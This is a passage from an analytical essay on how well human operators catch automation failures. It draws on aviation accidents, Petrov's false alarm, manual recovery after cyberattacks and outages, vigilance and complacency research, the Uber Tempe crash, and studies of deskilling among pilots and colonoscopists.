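Operators can also make an emergency worse. Sarter and colleagues compare successful rescues with similar emergencies that ended badly, including TransAsia flight 235, a turboprop that took off from Taipei in February 2015. Just after takeoff, a faulty automatic unit turned one propeller's blades edge-on to the wind, which removed that engine's thrust. The aircraft could have flown on the other engine, but the captain shut that one down by mistake, and 43 people died. They would probably have survived if nobody had intervened and the aircraft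 had kept climbing on one engine.

The crew of Air Transat flight 236, another of the 14, made a failure worse and then recovered from it. In August 2001, over the Atlantic, the pilots saw that one wing held less fuel than the other and opened a valve to even it out. The cause was a leak, so fuel from the fuller wing also went overboard. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided for about 19 minutes before landing in the Azores. All 306 people aboard survived.

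### Lion Air flights 043 and 610

The two Lion Air flights of October 2018 come close to a natural experiment because the same aircraft carried the same faulty sensor on consecutive days. According to the October 2019 final report by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, and an engineer in Bali installed it on 28 October, shortly before flight 043. KNKT could not establish that anyone had tested it properly after installation.

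As flight 043 left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, the warning for a stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. He compared his instruments with the standby set, concluded that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. The crew cut power to the tail motor, then went through three checklists. None included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, so they flew on to Jakarta with the warning still active.

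The captain then recorded for the engineers that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He did not mention that the column had been shaking or that he had switched off the tail motor. The engineers cleaned an electrical connector and flushed the system that measures air pressure. Their tests showed nothing wrong, and the aircraft left the next morning as flight 610.

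On flight 610 the captain kept countering MCAS while the first officer struggled to find the right checklist. The captain then handed over control. The first officer made shorter corrections, and within about a minute the aircraft was in its final dive.

KNKT listed the incomplete log among the factors that contributed to the crash, because it kept the engineers and the next crew from knowing what had happened. KNKT also classed flight 043 as a serious incident that required investigation. The first crew had contained the failure for only that flight. If the sensor had failed completely overnight and an engineer had replaced it, the statistics would have counted flight 043 as a safe landing.

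The off-duty pilot on flight 043 complicates the comparison, because both crews known to have faced the malfunction with only two pilots crashed. If the off-duty pilot did diagnose the fault, as the press reported, the safeguard was a third person whom airlines do not normally carry.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The case people cite most often for human judgement over automation is Stanislav Petrov's response to a missile warning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

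He gave several reasons in later interviews. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust a system so recently put into service, and ground radar showed nothing. He was still guessing, and said he had put the odds at about even. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the satellite's software could not handle.

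The automation failed and Petrov caught it. Whether this was a masked failure, and so supports the idea of a human backstop as strongly as it seems to, depends on what would have happened if he had passed the warning on. He had no authority to launch anything. His report would have gone up a chain of command to the Soviet leadership, and ground radar would have had several more minutes to show that no missiles were coming.

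In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no decision to launch nuclear weapons could rest on a single source, because it would need confirmation from radar, satellites and intelligence. The mission had an interest in saying so. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who studied Soviet command systems, thought the danger was real. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks before the false alarm, and in his view the whole Soviet system was primed to expect an attack and respond quickly.

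The evidence does not settle what the leadership would have done, but the case matters even if the mission was mostly right, because the stakes were so large. If a confirmed warning had a 1% chance of leading to a nuclear exchange that killed 100 million people, Petrov's judgement saved a million lives on average. None of the other failures in this section could have caused a catastrophe on that scale. But a single event cannot show how often operators catch such errors, and Petrov, who had trained as an engineer, doubted that his colleagues would have done the same. He described them as professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders.

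His superiors did not record it as a success either. They reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log during the alarm, and the public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

### Running by hand when the automation is gone

An averted accident may leave no trace, but the people who restore a system after its automation stops are easy to identify. These recoveries test whether anyone can still do the machine's job, which is a different ability from the one a pilot needs when MCAS activates wrongly. People usually have hours or days to respond, and the immediate harm is usually an interrupted service.

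On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. At one control centre, an operator watched the cursor move across his screen and switch off substations. He tried to take back control, but the hackers logged him out and changed his password. They also overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers again.

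The operators at the screens could not contain the attack, but field crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in March 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later and that staff were still operating breakers manually. When hackers cut power to part of Kyiv in December 2016, engineers again restored it by hand, in little more than an hour. Zetter also reported that many US grid control systems have no manual backup, so recovering from the same attack there could take much longer.

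Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, lost most of its computer network to ransomware in March 2019 and refused to pay. Its plants switched to manual controls and paper orders. Some of the knowledge this required was held by people who no longer worked there, and according to the BBC, some long-retired workers came back to show colleagues the old methods. Smelters kept going, but the division that presses aluminium into shapes ran at about half its normal output in the first days, and the unit that makes building parts almost stopped. Three months later, the company had spent about £45 million and had still not fully recovered.

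On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The lost automation was mostly ordinary office and scheduling software. A bug in an automatic check let the update through, and the company released it to everyone at once. Staff withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up far enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete a file, often after typing in a long recovery key. CrowdStrike said about 99% of the affected sensors were back online after ten days.

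People took over the work with mixed success. Airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand, and hospitals used paper records and postponed non-urgent operations. Delta Air Lines did worst among the large carriers. Its software for matching crews to flights fell so far behind that staff could not catch up manually, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Working out where thousands of pilots and cabin crew are, and which of them may legally fly, is too much to do by hand, so there was no longer a useful manual fallback for that task.

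The Japanese drinks company Asahi was in a similar position after a ransomware attack on 29 September 2025 stopped its domestic orders and shipments. Employees took orders by phone, on paper and by fax. Its six breweries in Japan restarted within days, and beer sales in October reached more than 90% of the previous year's level, though soft drink sales reached only about 60%. Electronic ordering began to return in December, and the company expected deliveries to be back to normal in February 2026. Asahi could run by hand for months because its customers still had phones and fax machines and its sales staff knew what they usually bought.

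## Why people miss failures in machines they watch

Asahi's employees could see that their ordering system had stopped, but when a machine keeps running and does so wrongly, its operator has to notice the fault before anyone can deal with it. If people are bad at noticing such faults, a company can keep all its operators and still lose much of its human safeguard, because m, the operator's miss probability, goes up.

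### What designers leave for the operator

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced the difficulty to how engineers divide up the work in industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to get rid of them, but can automate only the tasks that somebody knows how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Usually this means checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't.

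People are bad at monitoring machines. Bainbridge cites experiments, going back to Norman Mackworth's work around 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants make operators write readings in a log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without taking them in.

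Even a fully alert operator may be unable to tell whether the machine is right. Companies often install a computer because the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator cannot recheck its decisions as they happen, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has little basis for overruling the machine. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a machine "an impossible task".

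Taking over is also difficult because the operator usually has to do it when something has already gone wrong, and the automation may have hidden the early signs. If a tank springs a slow leak, a controller that holds the level steady will let in more liquid, and the gauge will look normal until the inlet valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. In plants that people ran by hand, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in at once has no time to do that. Bainbridge adds that someone who has only been watching may also have lost the skill to control the process, just when it takes more skill than usual.

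Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, it should do so automatically. If the process can wait several minutes while a person works out what is happening, that person can handle the shutdown. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built. Chemical engineers follow much the same reasoning in their rule that an analyst can assume a miss probability of 0.1 only if the operator has at least 15 minutes.

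Bainbridge's article argues from other people's research and reports no new measurements, and the half-hour limit does not translate directly into a value of m. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary by psychologists, goes further and calls perfect vigilance fundamentally impossible. That may well be true, but most jobs don't need it. Someone who glances at a gauge every two minutes will catch a fault that takes ten minutes to become dangerous, but will usually miss one that takes five seconds. How much imperfect attention matters depends on how fast the failure develops and what else the operator has to do.

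### Experiments on automation complacency

Automation complacency occurs when people come to expect an automated system to work and check it less well. Pilots and accident investigators had used the word "complacency" for years before Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured its effect on performance in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for pointers that drifted out of range.

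*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier account covering 24 participants, describes how a computer program shared the work of watching the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred at unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block. The program corrected most of them within four seconds, but the participant had to spot the rest and press a key. If the participant missed a fault, the gauge reset itself ten seconds after the fault began. The experimenters warned participants that the program was not completely reliable and told them to concentrate on the other two tasks.

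Everyone worked through twelve blocks. In the first ten, the program's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block for half of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the other group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. In the last two blocks, the program caught no faults for anyone.

The group whose program had constant reliability and the group whose program had changing reliability began by catching about the same share of its misses. After roughly 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was catching substantially fewer. The changing-reliability group was catching more than 80% after the fourth block, while the other group stayed far below that. When the program failed completely, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

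The program's steadiness seems to have affected people's attention more than its quality did. Among those whose program never changed, it made no significant difference whether the program caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block or only 9. When the experimenters gave people the gauges and nothing else to do, they caught the program's misses very efficiently, whatever its reliability. The trouble came from having to share attention, which is normal for pilots but not for everyone who watches a machine. Both results complicate the usual account of complacency, in which people stop checking because the machine is so good.

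The 1992 account also contains a cruder measurement of how much a supervisor notices. In a separate experiment, a computer took over one of the three tasks completely for ten minutes at a time and occasionally made a small error, such as letting the target drift. When asked afterwards, people reported noticing half the errors in the tracking task, 40% in the gauges and 25% in the fuel task, which corresponds to miss probabilities of 0.5 to 0.75. These are probably too high for a real operator, since the errors did no harm and people had to recall them later. Still, they are much worse than the 0.1 that HSE gives for a worker failing to respond to an alarm. The gap is plausible because an alarm draws the worker's attention to the problem.

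None of this shows how often a professional would miss a dangerous fault. The participants were ordinary adults with a few minutes of practice, and they saw a fault about every 40 seconds, whereas a real operator may wait years for one. That rarity could make real monitoring worse than anything in the experiment, although training and fear of the consequences could make it better.

### Taking over without a picture of what is happening

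An operator who notices a fault must still take over the process. The difficulty of doing so after watching the process without controlling it is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and the experimenters varied how much control participants kept. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide what to do and had poorer situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on around them.

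Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working things out to watching. A person who has to choose a route thinks about the alternatives and remembers why some were bad, while someone who watches a program choose may see the same map and remember much less. The amount of control people kept made a large difference, and they did best when the machine did part of the work and they still made decisions.

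Parasuraman and colleagues looked for a similar drop in performance in their 1992 account and did not find one. Their participants did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten, and then took it back, four times over. They performed about as well after the automated period as a comparison group that had never had automation. Ten minutes may be too short for people to lose their mental picture of a task, or the tasks may have been too simple to need much of one. The participants also knew when they would have to take over, unlike a crew dealing with a sudden fault.

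### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

The degree of automation is how much of the work of sensing, deciding and acting the machine does in place of the person. A medical monitor that beeps at an abnormal pulse does a little of this work, software that suggests a diagnosis does more, and a pump that picks and delivers the dose does nearly all of it. The degree of automation has risen over the long period the accident record covers. If operators cope worse as it rises, a safety record from lightly automated years may come from operators who were better placed to catch failures than today's are.

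Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation went with better performance and less workload as long as the machine worked, but with worse performance and poorer situation awareness when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. They defend the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation.

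Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one from least to most automated and from worst to best performance, then calculated how well the two orders agreed, on a scale from −1 to +1. While the automation worked, the average was +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine. Performance tended to worsen with more automation in five of those nine, showed essentially no relation to it in three, and tended to improve in one.

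The effect looked strongest where the machine went from informing people to choosing the action for them. In experiments that included this change, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured it, so the figure is fragile. Rankings also show the direction of an effect but not its size. A rise in an operator's miss probability from 0.10 to 0.12 would get the same rank as a rise from 0.10 to 0.90, so these numbers can't give a value for m.

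The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. To test whether the effect holds for professionals, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three higher degrees of automation. At some point, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others and had better situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

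Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study was no proper test. Their main point was that the wrong thing had failed. The valve stuck, but the procedure system kept working and may well have helped the crew deal with the valve. To test the effect, the procedure system itself would have had to go wrong, for instance by suggesting a mistaken step. They also objected that:

- the situation awareness test asked which readings were important, which a well-trained operator knows anyway, and not what the readings were at that moment
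- the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in the failure
- eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference
- the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased

The reply is right about the valve, and that makes the nuclear study more informative about how crews handle broken equipment while the automation still works. Many failures on airliners are like the stuck valve. An engine fails or a sensor dies, and the crew has working automation to help. The only experiment here with professional crews found no sign that more automation weakens their performance on such failures, though a study of eight crews could easily miss a moderate effect. The operators felt out of the loop, but that is weak evidence compared with how they actually performed.

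MCAS was the other kind of failure, in which the automation itself did the wrong thing. The evidence that more automation makes people worse at responding to such failures comes mostly from students doing simplified tasks. It makes the effect likely but doesn't show how large it is in a cockpit or a control room. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question remains open for real workplaces.

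### Whether "complacency" blames people for paying attention sensibly

Some researchers think the word "complacency" should be dropped. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki's argument from 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator can't watch everything at once. If one of five instruments almost never goes wrong, the operator should look at it less often than the others, and will therefore occasionally miss a fault on it. Missing a fault doesn't prove that the operator was wrong to be looking elsewhere.

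Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue more generally that the concept of complacency replaces one label with another instead of breaking it into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. *The danger of losing situation awareness* quotes a dialogue by the psychologist John Flach that shows the explanation is circular. The dialogue attributes a loss of situation awareness to complacency, then gives that same loss as the evidence of complacency.

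This is a fair criticism of many accident reports, in which an investigator who knows the outcome concludes that somebody should have been watching. It is a weaker criticism of the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues counted faults and key presses, and the two groups differed in how many faults they caught under the same instructions. That finding does not depend on any assumption about the participants' state of mind.

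*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* examines whether this inattention is sensible. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this type and finds the best one, which turned out to be the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty than necessary, so at least some of their inattention was not sensible. That conclusion depends on the penalties in the model, though, and someone who valued the other tasks more highly could reach a different one.

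An operator who misses half the failures has an m of 0.5, and the accidents are the same whether the inattention was reasonable or due to laziness. The reason matters when a company decides how to respond. Telling people to concentrate harder will not help someone who already divides attention well, so the company would have to change the job, for example by adding an alarm or removing a competing task.

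When operators sensibly check a reliable machine less, the accident record can also hide improvements in the machine. In the imaginary system with the good operator, ten dangerous failures per million operations led to one accident on average, with half of that rate due to the operator's own mistakes. Suppose new software cuts the failures to one per million, and the operator, seeing so few, reasonably checks less and now misses half. Missed failures still cause half an accident per million operations (1 × 0.5), and the operator's own mistakes still cause the other half, so the record stays at one per million although the machine has become ten times safer. Removing the operator would now not change the average accident rate. It is uncertain whether operators adjust in this way, since the level of reliability made no difference in the 1992 experiment.

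Critics of the word complacency are not arguing for fewer operators. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, hold that engineers wrongly treat variability in human performance as a defect, when it fills the gaps between the work designers imagined and the work people actually have to do. On their view, most systems run as well as they do because people keep adjusting. They say the 737 MAX pilots, who did not know the software existed, never got the chance to develop the abilities they needed to deal with it.

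### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber required the operator behind the wheel to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events from the car's recordings.

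| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched its classification among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and planned no braking for her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that it was about to hit a bicycle, and held back from braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
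| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Started to steer left |

The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It could also allow for someone crossing away from a crosswalk only after classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

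Uber had built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system would check the hazard or the operator would take over, but the system gave her no signal that the pause had begun. If the system then found that even maximum braking could not prevent a collision, it would sound an alert and slow gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The designers had, in effect, assigned a very small m to a person who might have about a second to act.

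An attentive driver would have had longer than that. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. At 45 mph, it needed about 75 feet to stop with the braking that Tempe police thought the car and road allowed. A driver who took a second and a half to react would have used another 100 feet, so one who saw Herzberg from 243 feet away could have stopped well short of her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

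The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and glanced away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Her job was close to the one Bainbridge had described. She was alone, on her second loop of a fixed 11-mile route, in a car that had been driving itself without trouble for 19 minutes. Few people would call watching television a sensible division of attention. The half-hour limit on vigilance does not explain much, since she had put the phone in place at the start of the drive.

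Uber made the job of supervising its test cars harder and checked on its operators less than it could have. According to Fortune (2019), the company cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while GM's Cruise used two. A new tablet display had simplified the work, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but Uber rarely looked at the footage. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, monitored attentiveness in real time and let the Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own system.

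Uber also changed its software so that the system keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which the operator did not do. Engineers can more easily show that a program handles a crash they have already studied than one they have not foreseen, so we can infer little from this about how many other dangerous failures the new version had.

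### Poor monitoring in the past as well as the present

The evidence about monitoring supports the objection's third premise, that the remaining operators are losing the ability to intervene. But it also weakens the second, that operators contained a large share of failures in the past. The experiments describe ordinary human attention, and there is no reason to think that attention was better in 1990. If operators were always poor monitors, they caught fewer failures, and the machines must have been safer than the objection assumes.

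If operators caused no accidents of their own, the safety record would overstate the machine's safety tenfold at HSE's miss rate of 0.1, but only 1.3 to 2 times at the rates of 0.5 to 0.75 from the 1992 experiment. If operators caused half the accidents on record, removing them would make no difference at a miss rate of 0.5, and the machine would be safer without them at 0.75.

Anyone who uses laboratory results to argue that today's operators are weak therefore needs a reason to think earlier operators were stronger. One possible reason is that automation has increased, since a pilot who is flying by hand is not out of the loop. Another is loss of practice. In 1983 Bainbridge reported concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have.

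Failures also differ in how easy they are to notice, which a single value of m doesn't show. When an airliner's system breaks down, there is usually a warning and often a checklist, so the crew's task is more like answering an alarm than watching for a fault. When the automation does the wrong thing without any warning, as in Tempe, the person has to notice it unaided. Suppose a machine has five dangerous failures per million operations. Four set off an alarm, and operators miss 10% of those. One gives no warning, and operators miss it 60% of the time. The record would show one accident per million operations, with 0.6 coming from the silent failure. Without operators, all five failures would become accidents, and 3.6 of the four extra accidents would come from failures that had an alarm.

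The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever operators answer alarms much better than they spot silent faults, unless silent faults are far more common. Operators then contribute most by handling failures that a sensor has already detected. Designers also have the best chance of automating the response to these failures, provided that it is as simple as closing a valve. When an airliner loses an engine over the sea, detecting the failure is easier than deciding where to land, and somebody still has to make that decision.

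## How operators lose skills they no longer practise

Choosing where to land a damaged airliner takes judgement, and pilots develop judgement by using it. Automation now does much of the work that used to give operators this practice. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it because a machine does the task. Like inattention, it raises m, the operator's miss probability, but a deskilled operator may notice the fault at once and still not know what to do.

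Experts get worse at a task when they stop doing it, and people who join after it is automated may never learn it. An organisation may decide that keeping its staff in practice costs more than it is worth. One person's skills can decline within months, but it takes decades before nobody in a workforce has ever done the job by hand.

Bainbridge described how experienced operators in a process plant change a setting with as few adjustments as possible, so that the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. She expected experts who had only watched the plant for a long time to control it like beginners, because fine timing fades without use. Operators who are out of practice also find it harder to diagnose a fault. If a reading swings after they make an adjustment, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they turned the valve too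 far.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and abnormal flights with the autopilot, by hand, and, in the hardest condition, by hand using only the basic instrument readings. Testers graded their performance and asked what they were thinking about.

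Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills, like riding a bike, "tend to stick around" once learned well. Cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation.

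Thinking skills may well matter more than hand-flying skills for containing a failure. The Lion Air captain who landed safely had compared his instruments with the standby set and worked out that his own were wrong. Casner and colleagues could not measure how much ability their 16 pilots had lost, because they had no earlier scores for them. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map.

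In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots each fly an approach to a runway by hand, using only the basic instruments. The sample included captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who may make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than time since flight school, total flying experience or experience on the aircraft type. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommended extra training in manual skills for long-haul crews, or moving pilots between short-haul and long-haul work more often.

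This is good evidence that a long career does not make up for a lack of recent practice, but weaker evidence that practice alone caused the difference, because airlines had already decided who flew which routes and the groups may have differed in other ways. An earlier, smaller test also suggests that pilots lose skills they do not practise. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate.

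The studies conflict less than they seem to. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Casner's team counted significant deviations from speed, altitude or course, while Haslbeck and Hörmann measured how closely pilots followed an ideal path. A pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague without deviating enough to count as an error in Casner's test. Such imprecision is usually harmless, since cockpit audits found that even approaches that failed the airlines' own criteria nearly always ended in a normal landing. Failing to recognise a broken instrument is more dangerous. None of these researchers tested whether out-of-practice pilots let more failures become accidents, so their results do not give a value for m.

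### Fewer growths found at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence that AI deskills experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspected growths in the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

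Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It switched itself on or off according to the date, so doctors had its help on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

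Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas fell by about a fifth. Nobody knows what share really had one. If it was 40% in both periods, the doctors missed 29% of those patients before and 44% after. Most of the missed adenomas were probably small, because the doctors found advanced adenomas at about the same rate in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after.

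The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Shorter inspections of the bowel would be a sign of haste, but Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers did not report inspection times.

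The patients may have changed too. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. The fall also varied between centres, and the one with the best initial rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* treats this pattern as a sign that the best performers lose most. But as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway.

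With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before the software was introduced. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that something was lowering detection whether or not the software was on. Deskilling could do that, and so could a busier clinic or a different mix of patients.

The doctors also kept practising without AI. They did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, not counting those the researchers left out, compared with 795 in the first. Experts with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to spot a growth in three months if they still work unaided nearly half the time. If the software did cause the fall, a change of habit is a more likely explanation. The doctors may have got used to waiting for a marker to appear, and an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that people's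 eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI assistance.

### What later colonoscopy studies found

A bad habit might disappear once doctors stop using the software, and a Norwegian study partly tests this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

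| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up the software than before using it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but not a smaller one. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so the study could have missed a decline that affected only the smallest growths.

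The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. If so, it would matter most in a sudden outage, when doctors have had no time to readjust.

At a Japanese centre, however, doctors worked both with and without AI for three years and did not get worse at working without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 matched patients there, half of whom were examined in rooms with AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even in the rooms without it. But three years of extra experience could hide some deskilling, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI.

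The same data started a separate argument about whether AI distracts doctors from serious growths. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without the software and 0.7% with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggested that the software's markers draw attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answered that there were only 31 and 16 cancers, respectively, that AI should have made little difference to finding cancers that large, and that the two groups of patients had probably differed.

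The two larger studies did not reproduce the Polish result. Routine use of AI may still make experts worse when they work without it, but the evidence is thin, and workload or patient mix explains the Polish figures about as well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own study "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to letters about it.

### Workers who never did the job by hand

Every doctor in the Polish study had long experience before the software arrived. Bainbridge remarked that the first automated plants relied on skills from earlier manual work, which explains why the damage can appear a generation late. While the veterans remain, the company's accident record reflects both the automation and the people who know how to manage without it.

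In the imaginary system from earlier, the loss would appear slowly. Per million operations, the machine fails dangerously ten times and operators cause half an accident themselves. Suppose veterans miss 5% of the failures throughout their careers, while newcomers who have only ever watched the machine miss 30%. If the veterans retire at a steady rate over 30 years, accidents rise from 1 per million operations to about 1.4 after five years, 2.25 after 15 and 3.5 after 30. Someone running a small fleet could not tell the early rise from chance. By the time it was obvious, many of the people who could have trained the newcomers would have left. Norsk Hydro could still call back retired workers in 2019, but a company can do this only while people with the old skills are available.

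The calculation assumes that newcomers become worse operators. Bainbridge argued that they do, but had no measurements. She held that operators learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results, and that people taught the same knowledge in a classroom won't understand or remember much of it.

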